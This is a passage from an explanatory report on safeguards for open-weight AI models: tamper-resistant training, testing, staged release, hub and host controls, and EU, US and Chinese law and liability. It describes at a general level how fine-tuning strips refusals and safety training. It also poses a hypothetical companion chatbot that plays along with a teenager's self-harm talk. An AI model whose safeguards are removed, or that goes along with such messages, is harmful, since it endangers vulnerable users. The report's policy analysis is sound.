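A more promising approach is to build in resistance to tampering from the start of training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from a model's main training data and then, at intervals during training, used some of that text to adjust the weights so that the correct next token became less likely. For a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as after filtering alone. If the same ratio held for the models in *Deep Ignorance*,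 an attack that cost $100 would cost $2,000. That might stop a casual attacker, but not a well-funded group.

Glarou and Jaggi used medicine only as a convenient test topic. A chat app built on a model with medicine suppressed would be useless to the man asking about ibuprofen, so a sponsor would have to suppress a much narrower topic without damaging related ones. They found that stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at other text, though the trade-off improved as models got larger.

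### Testing and delaying a release

Since an attacker can alter the weights, a sponsor needs to test altered copies as well as the model it plans to publish. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and found that even the altered model stayed below its threshold for high risk. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release. Merging a model with another, compressing it or deleting parts of it can also weaken its safeguards, but researchers have studied these kinds of tampering much less than fine-tuning.

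A safety test is useful only if a bad result can stop the release. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of gpt-oss to run more safety tests, and the company released the model less than four weeks later.

A company can also release a model in stages, so that it can see what people try to do with the model while it can still change its mind. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, and watched for misuse of the smaller versions before it released the largest. Meta offered Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model for ten weeks before publishing the weights, and Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights because of its hacking ability.

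Customers of a closed model can't alter its weights, so the company learns little about what they would do with an altered copy. It could learn more by letting selected customers fine-tune the model on its own servers. Giving the files to a limited group is riskier because they can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA did within about a week.

A company can also give users most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server. Each new token then requires at least one trip over the internet. If a trip takes 50 milliseconds, a 200-token answer takes at least 10 seconds longer. Attackers can often reconstruct the missing part if it is small, and nobody knows how well the method would protect a very large model. A model released this way isn't open-weight until the company releases the remaining layers.

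The most reliable measure is to keep the weights closed, as Meta has done with Muse Wonder. This gives defenders time, but only until another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

### How Meta judged its own releases

When Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, it gave its independent directors authority over the safety criteria for future releases, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). That could help, since these directors don't have a product to launch. But their independence is limited because Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes and can replace them. In September, Constantin reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) that Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3.

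Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers three catastrophic risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over an AI system. Muse Glimmer fell outside the framework's definition of frontier AI because it is generally weaker than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway and rated it "moderate or lower" in all three areas, according to the model card reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*.

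Only the chemical and biological rating came from tests of Glimmer itself. On a test of practical problems in virology, Glimmer scored 37 per cent, compared with 43.5 for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 48 for Kimi K3. On questions about laboratory procedures, it scored 80.2 per cent, much closer to Kimi's 81.9. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible because larger open-weight models could already do more.

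That is a reasonable argument about marginal risk, but it leaves out that Glimmer, unlike Kimi K3, can run on a home computer. The comparison with Gemma, which is about the same size as Glimmer, is therefore more useful, and it supports Meta's conclusion fairly well.

Meta inferred the other two ratings from those of the original Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found that model's remaining risk acceptable when people used it inside Meta AI, where the company could filter and monitor requests. A rating that depended on those protections wouldn't apply to a downloaded model. However, independent evidence suggests that Muse Spark's hacking ability was limited. In Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved four of six hard or expert challenges at least once but couldn't complete an attack from start to finish.

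The case for Muse Spark Open is harder to judge. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) states that the closed 1.1 model reached the "high risk" threshold without added protections, though not for loss of control. Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" after adding several layers of protection. Three months after the report, it published the weights of the next version, 1.2.

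Meta gave that version additional safety training and announced that it met the framework's thresholds for release. It published detailed results with the model and promised a full evaluation report later. But fine-tuning usually removes this kind of safety training, and Meta's announcement mentions no attempt to remove it. The model can also run at home, on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Meta should have published the full report first, so that outsiders could look for mistakes in it before the release.

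### What other sponsors have published

Of the four other large sponsors compared here, OpenAI published the most thorough safety work, at least for their main 2025 releases. For gpt-oss, it described how it had filtered some dangerous biology out of the training data and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Three outside expert groups reviewed its plan for testing altered copies of the model, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggestions.

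In its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's safety without a filter as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and found that the model was safer with the filter DeepSeek uses in its own service. The company warned that others could fine-tune away the model's protections and advised anyone running R1 to add a similar filter.

Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes an automated test with harmful requests, some of them disguised, and compares the results with those of DeepSeek and Qwen models. Alibaba's main report on Qwen3 is almost entirely about what the models can do, but a few months later the company released Qwen3Guard, a set of open-weight filters that label text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The smallest has only 0.6 billion parameters, so even a small app maker can afford to run it.

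DeepSeek and Moonshot tested whether their released models refuse harmful requests. Those tests help an honest app maker predict what a model will do with ordinary users, but they don't measure how dangerous it becomes when someone removes the refusals, which a government or a hospital's security team needs to know. Government testers can supply some of that information, but if they get the weights at the same time as everyone else, they can only warn people.

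### Removing models from hubs

Hugging Face bans sexual content involving children and sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts. It can delete a model, restrict who may download it or close the uploader's account. These powers matter because most people who want a harmful variant can't make one and have to find one that someone else has made.

Civitai, where Hawkins and colleagues found most of the models depicting real people, banned all such models in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. By July, the news site 404 Media had found that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, often under names that hid whom they depicted. The ban probably still helped, since people could no longer find a model of a celebrity or a classmate by typing in a name, but anyone who had saved the files could share them on another site.

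Hubs can block an exact copy of a banned file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this stops only careless uploaders. Comparing weights would catch lightly altered copies, and Casper and colleagues describe methods that can reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights. A hub that finds one abusive model could use these methods to look for related models.

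Testing what every model can do would be much more expensive. Running a $100 fine-tuning attack on each of Hugging Face's 3 million models would cost $300 million. A hub could instead test only the 1.5 per cent of models that account for nearly all downloads, for about $4.5 million. That would be a sensible way to look for dangerous general-purpose models, but it would miss a variant that a few boys had made to depict a girl in their class.

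Deleting an original model doesn't remove its copies. The company Runway took down its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, and other users soon put the same weights back on Hugging Face.

### Filtering and monitoring by hosts

A host can check every request and answer with a small filter model that users can't switch off. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights for each token, so a filter with 1 billion weights that reads the same text adds about 2.4 per cent to the computing. Hosts can also ban customers, report crimes and refuse to run variants with the safeguards removed.

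In 2025 Microsoft's cloud filtered many hosted open-weight models by default, while Amazon made its main filtering tools optional. One setting can't suit every app maker, because some might reasonably want a weaker filter, for a crime novel or a service that helps victims of abuse.

Privacy promises make monitoring harder. A host that keeps no records can still block a single request for a bomb recipe, but it can't notice a customer who gathers the same information over three weeks through harmless-looking questions. An attacker can also divide the questions among several hosts. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek V3, so a customer banned by one could try 15 others. Hosts could share information about banned customers, as banks do about fraud, although a customer banned by mistake would then be shut out by all of them.

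### Removing apps from stores

Apple and Google can remove a harmful app whatever model it runs on. Since early 2024, Google Play has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results without leaving the app. Both companies ban apps that undress people in photographs.

They don't enforce these rules consistently. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could make such images. Apple removed 28 after the group contacted it. Developers advertised many of these apps as harmless photo editors or face-swapping tools, so a reviewer would have had to try making such an image to discover the problem.

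Removing an app from an app store mostly affects new users. When DeepSeek's app disappeared from South Korean app stores in February 2025 over privacy concerns, people who already had it could keep using it, and others could use the website. App stores have even less control over apps that let users load any model. Apple can check such an app with a harmless model, but the user may load a different one later.

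### What still works on a home computer

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and runs it on a computer at home.

| Measure | Does it still protect others? | How the user can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Partly | Fine-tune the model on the missing material, or put it in the prompt |
| Training the model to refuse or resist tampering | Rarely for long | Fine-tune it for a few hundred steps, or download a copy someone else has altered |
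| Testing, staged release and board review | Only if the company withheld the weights or fixed the danger first | Use another company's model |
| Removal from a hub | No, if the user already has a copy | Keep the file, or get it from someone else |
| Filtering and monitoring by a host | No | Run the model without a host |
| Removal from an app store | No | Use ordinary desktop software |

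## What does the law require, and who answers when an application does harm?

Sponsors take most of these precautions by choice, but the European Union requires some of them for the most capable models. The United States relies mainly on voluntary tests, and China regulates the services that the public uses. All three systems are hard to apply when one company trains a model, another alters it and a third sells the app.

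### What the AI Act asks of a model's provider

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for apps and for the general-purpose models they use. As a guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion weights and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, its training took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, well above that threshold.

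The Act calls the company that develops a model and offers it in the EU under its own name the provider. Uploading weights to a hub counts as offering them, and the provider is the sponsor, not the hub. A provider has five basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give app makers the information they need to understand what the model can and can't do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
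- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

A free and open-source release removes the first, second and fifth duties, on the reasoning that published weights and architecture already make a model fairly transparent. But they reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the summary are still required.

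However, the licence has to be genuinely free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out licences that ban commercial use, limit the number of users, or charge for use above a certain scale. Llama 4 fails because of its limit of 700 million users. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open probably fail too, since large hosts must negotiate terms. GLM-5.3 is a closer case, because its security review applies only to very large hosts, but the guidelines allow proportionate restrictions meant to protect public safety. Qwen3 and Gemma 4, both under Apache 2.0, should pass.

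### Why the most capable models lose the exemption

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The same rules apply to models with an open licence. Publishing a model's architecture may help an app maker understand the model, but it doesn't make a cyberattack less likely.

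A model that uses 42 billion weights per token, as Muse Spark Open does, reaches the threshold after about 40 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek V3, the model behind R1, fell short because it used 37 billion weights per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

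A provider above the threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. Open-weight sponsors can readily make this case because their models usually trail the closed leaders by several months. The European Commission (2025) expects the standard to rise as models improve, so a sponsor might win the argument by delaying its release. But the Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason to drop the classification, which is sensible for open weights because their safeguards rarely last.

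### When an adapter becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Qwen3-8B, a third is about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 2.4 million times the 2.4 × 10¹⁷ that the makers of the dinner app used for fine-tuning.

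If an adapter can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. An adapter that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and data, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the adapter must also take on the full safety duties. Cursor would be a provider in the EU if it really used three times as much computing on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on the base model.

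The test is easy to apply but measures the wrong thing for safety. A few hundred training steps can remove a model's refusals, and someone who adapts a model this way stays millions of times below the limit. The Commission could still act, because under the guidelines the underlying question is whether the model's abilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

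App makers can also become providers without intending to. If a sponsor clearly excludes the EU from its release, an app maker who builds the model into an app sold there takes on the sponsor's duties. Llama 4's terms probably don't count as a clear exclusion, because they let EU residents use apps that others have built.

### What applies when

In July 2026 the EU postponed parts of the Act and added a new ban. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These dates combine the Commission's with those in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026:

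- **2 August 2025:** The duties for new general-purpose models began.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gained the power to enforce them, and chatbots had to start telling users that they are talking to AI.
- **2 December 2026:** The new ban began. It covers AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.
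- **2 August 2027:** Models released before August 2025, including Llama 4 and Qwen3, must comply.
- **2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028:** The rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or built into regulated products, take effect.

The Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems from its rules for apps, but not from its bans or from the duty to tell users they are talking to AI.

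A model provider that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission could make the sponsor of an open-weight model take down the files, and could stop European companies from offering them, but it couldn't retrieve existing copies.

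### Does the exemption make sponsors more open?

Xu and colleagues studied the effects of a law that makes openness compulsory. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines a law like the AI Act, which lets the sponsor choose whether to open a model but makes closed models more expensive.

The sponsor chooses a degree of openness *ω*, from 0 for a closed model to 1 for one with everything public and no restrictions. The regulator sets a threshold *θ*. A sponsor below it pays *p*, which can stand for the cost of the paperwork that an open model avoids. An app maker then improves the model's performance from *α*₀ to *α*₁, and the sponsor earns

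(*εω* + *δ*(1 − *ω*))*α*₁ − *α*₀*ω* − *c*(1 − *ω*)*α*₁ − *p*,

where *p* applies only if *ω* is below *θ*. Here *δ* is the share of revenue the sponsor gets from a closed model, *ε* is the value of a good reputation from openness, and *c* is the cost of hosting. Opening the model loses revenue and costs money to do properly. It also saves on hosting and makes the app maker's work cheaper, so the final product is better:

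*α*₁ = *α*₀ + *ω*(1 − *δ*(1 − *ω*) − *cω*)/2.

Suppose *δ* is 0.8, *ε* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.01. A sponsor with a weak model (*α*₀ = 0.1) earns 0.079 before any penalty if it keeps the model closed. If the threshold is 0.5 and the sponsor meets it, the app maker raises performance to 0.249 and the sponsor earns 0.061. It will therefore open the model only if the penalty is more than 0.018, or 23 per cent of what it would otherwise earn. The same calculation for a model ten times as strong gives a very different answer:

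| Threshold for "open" | Penalty needed for the weak model | Penalty needed for the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% of closed earnings | 99% of closed earnings |
| 0.8 | 71% of closed earnings | No penalty works; the sponsor would withdraw the model |

A stricter definition can therefore lead a company to close its model. With a penalty of 30 per cent, the weak model's sponsor would meet a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.8 it would close the model and pay the penalty. Qiu and colleagues also find cases with weak models where regulation leaves both companies better off, because the app maker's improvements create more revenue to share.

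The AI Act's paperwork costs a large company far less than 23 per cent of what a good closed model earns. The exemption might lead a sponsor to drop an awkward clause from a small model's licence, but it is very unlikely to lead Meta to open Muse Wonder. It offers no benefit for models with systemic risk. These figures are based on a fixed revenue share, whereas Qiu and colleagues let the two companies bargain over it. Their analysis also leaves out rival sponsors and the harm a release might do, so it can't establish how open models should be.

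### Washington's voluntary tests

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 aimed at AI's catastrophic risks. In August the White House showed companies a framework for testing advanced models for cybersecurity risks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the framework, that it would focus on the best American models and wouldn't apply to open-weight ones. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering American companies' open models. The review is voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check the wording.

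The case for the exemption is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones, and that heavy rules could help China win the AI race. In August, Kimi K3's results in the government hacking tests broadly supported the first point. But a review before release matters most for open models, because nobody can take their weights back afterward. The worry about China also applies less to a voluntary test than to a law, since a company in a hurry could decline the test.

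The government's wider attitude to open-weight models is unclear. Its 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged them, but its 24-page technology strategy of August 2026 doesn't mention them, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

### Limits on Chinese models

American companies could still legally use Chinese open-weight models in October 2026, but officials had considered several ways to discourage them. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), summarising a report by Axios, lists security warnings, procurement limits and an order that would make American hosts liable if a Chinese model was compromised. Another option was to add Chinese developers to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to send certain goods and technology. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan,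 2026) reports that a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

The list restricts what Americans send to a company, so a listing wouldn't on its own forbid anyone to download a lab's published weights. It could still frighten away hosts that have contracts with the lab. ChinaTechNews.com's claim that a listing would effectively block American access to a lab's technology is probably too strong.

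On 24 July, four days after the Axios report, technology companies published the open letter defending open weights. Constantin (2026) counted 25 initial signatories in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that OpenAI signed afterwards. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) put the total at 32.

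The letter's signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Both points are fair, but neither shows that every model should be open, since a hospital can defend itself with a closed model and several closed labs already compete. The signatories are more convincing on distillation, where they ask for laws against specific misconduct instead of limits on the whole technique.

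David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to remove their open-source competition. Those labs would gain from a ban on Chinese models, but the security concerns could still be valid. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it would gain from the opposite policy.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had neither put the Chinese labs on the Entity List nor banned their models. Congress was considering narrower limits. The proposed China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to ban models from ten companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, along with models substantially derived from theirs.

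That second rule would be difficult to apply. Comparing weights can show that a model is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, but not that it was distilled from Qwen, because distillation trains a model on another model's outputs without copying its weights. If the makers of the dinner app had fine-tuned an American model on recipes from GLM-5.2, they might not know whether their model counted as "derived". A company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon would probably avoid Chinese models altogether.

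The rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in other countries, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. App makers can still use Qwen, but Chinese sponsors may find it harder to train its successors.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It has no exemption for open weights, but a model that uses 42 billion weights per token would have to be trained on about 400 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, so the law probably covers few open-weight models.

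A second California law, SB 243, matters more for consumer apps. It applies to the company that offers a companion chatbot, whoever trained the model. The company must have a procedure for messages about suicide. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. Since November 2025, New York has also required companion apps to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts.

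In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The same order said that a proposed federal law to override them should exempt child-safety rules.

### Chinese rules on services and weights

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to companies that only develop a model. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. An app that uses a model already on file can register through a simpler process, but must show the model's name and filing number. Chinese users can therefore often look up which registered model an app uses. The EU and the United States don't generally require apps to disclose this.

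Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. In December 2025 the regulator proposed further rules for companion apps, including a requirement for a guardian's consent before minors use them for emotional support.

Publishing weights on Hugging Face doesn't by itself count as offering a public service under the 2023 rules. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) warns that Chinese labs seeking to comply with EU rules could face limits on exporting frontier model weights. If such limits exist, they didn't stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The article also says that models with at least 70 billion parameters have systemic risk under the AI Act, but the Act has no such threshold.

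### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives an injured person no compensation. Europeans seeking compensation will rely mainly on the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer has to pay for injuries caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless, and psychological harm counts if a doctor recognises it. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms.

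The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteer who wrote it. If the dinner app gave a recipe that put someone in hospital, its makers couldn't escape liability by blaming a hobbyist's free adapter.

It is less clear whether Alibaba supplies Qwen "outside a commercial activity". A court could well decide that giving weights away to attract cloud customers is a commercial activity, but no court has yet ruled on this under the new directive.

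### A companion app harms a teenager

Suppose a small company launches a companion app in January 2027. An adapter fine-tuned Qwen for role-play and made it less cautious, and a host runs the modified model. The app maker gives the model hidden instructions never to step out of character. A 15-year-old tells the character for weeks that she wants to hurt herself. The character plays along, and she is badly injured.

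Her strongest claim is against the app maker. In the EU she has to show that the app was defective and caused the injury, but a court can order the company to disclose its instructions, tests and chat records. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove but one is likely, the court can presume it. The company could argue that the app worked and only its words were harmful. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that bad health advice in a newspaper didn't make the newspaper a defective product. That argument seems weaker for an app designed to respond to one person over several weeks, but this is untested.

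In California she could sue under SB 243 if the app had no proper procedure for such messages. She could also claim negligence or defective design. Another state law stops the company from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The closest precedent is the case of the 14-year-old who died after using Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the app's design to go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat its output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

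Claims against the other three are harder:

| Party | Claim in the EU | Claim in California | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Maker of a defective component | Negligence, or a defective product if it sells models | A hobbyist who gave the model away is largely protected |
| Sponsor (Alibaba) | Maker of a defective component | Defective component or failure to warn | The adapter weakened the caution after release |
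| Host | Provider of a defective service within the product | Negligence | It only ran the model the app maker chose |

Alibaba's defence would be strong if the original model responded well to the same messages. If the original also went along with them, the girl could argue that the defect was there from the start. The Florida judge let the family pursue Google as the maker of a component, but the family said Google had helped develop Character.AI's technology, whereas Alibaba may never have heard of this app. In California, Alibaba could also argue that publishing weights worldwide doesn't give a local court power over it.

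The host would face a greater risk of liability if it had used a badly compressed copy of the model or ignored complaints. In the United States, it might also rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for information that others provide. Courts haven't settled whether a model's answer counts as someone else's information.

The girl may need one of these claims to succeed. If a court awards her €2 million and the app maker earns $4,000 a month, a judgment against the app maker alone is worth very little. Under the EU directive, she can collect the full amount from any liable company, and the companies then have to divide the cost among themselves.
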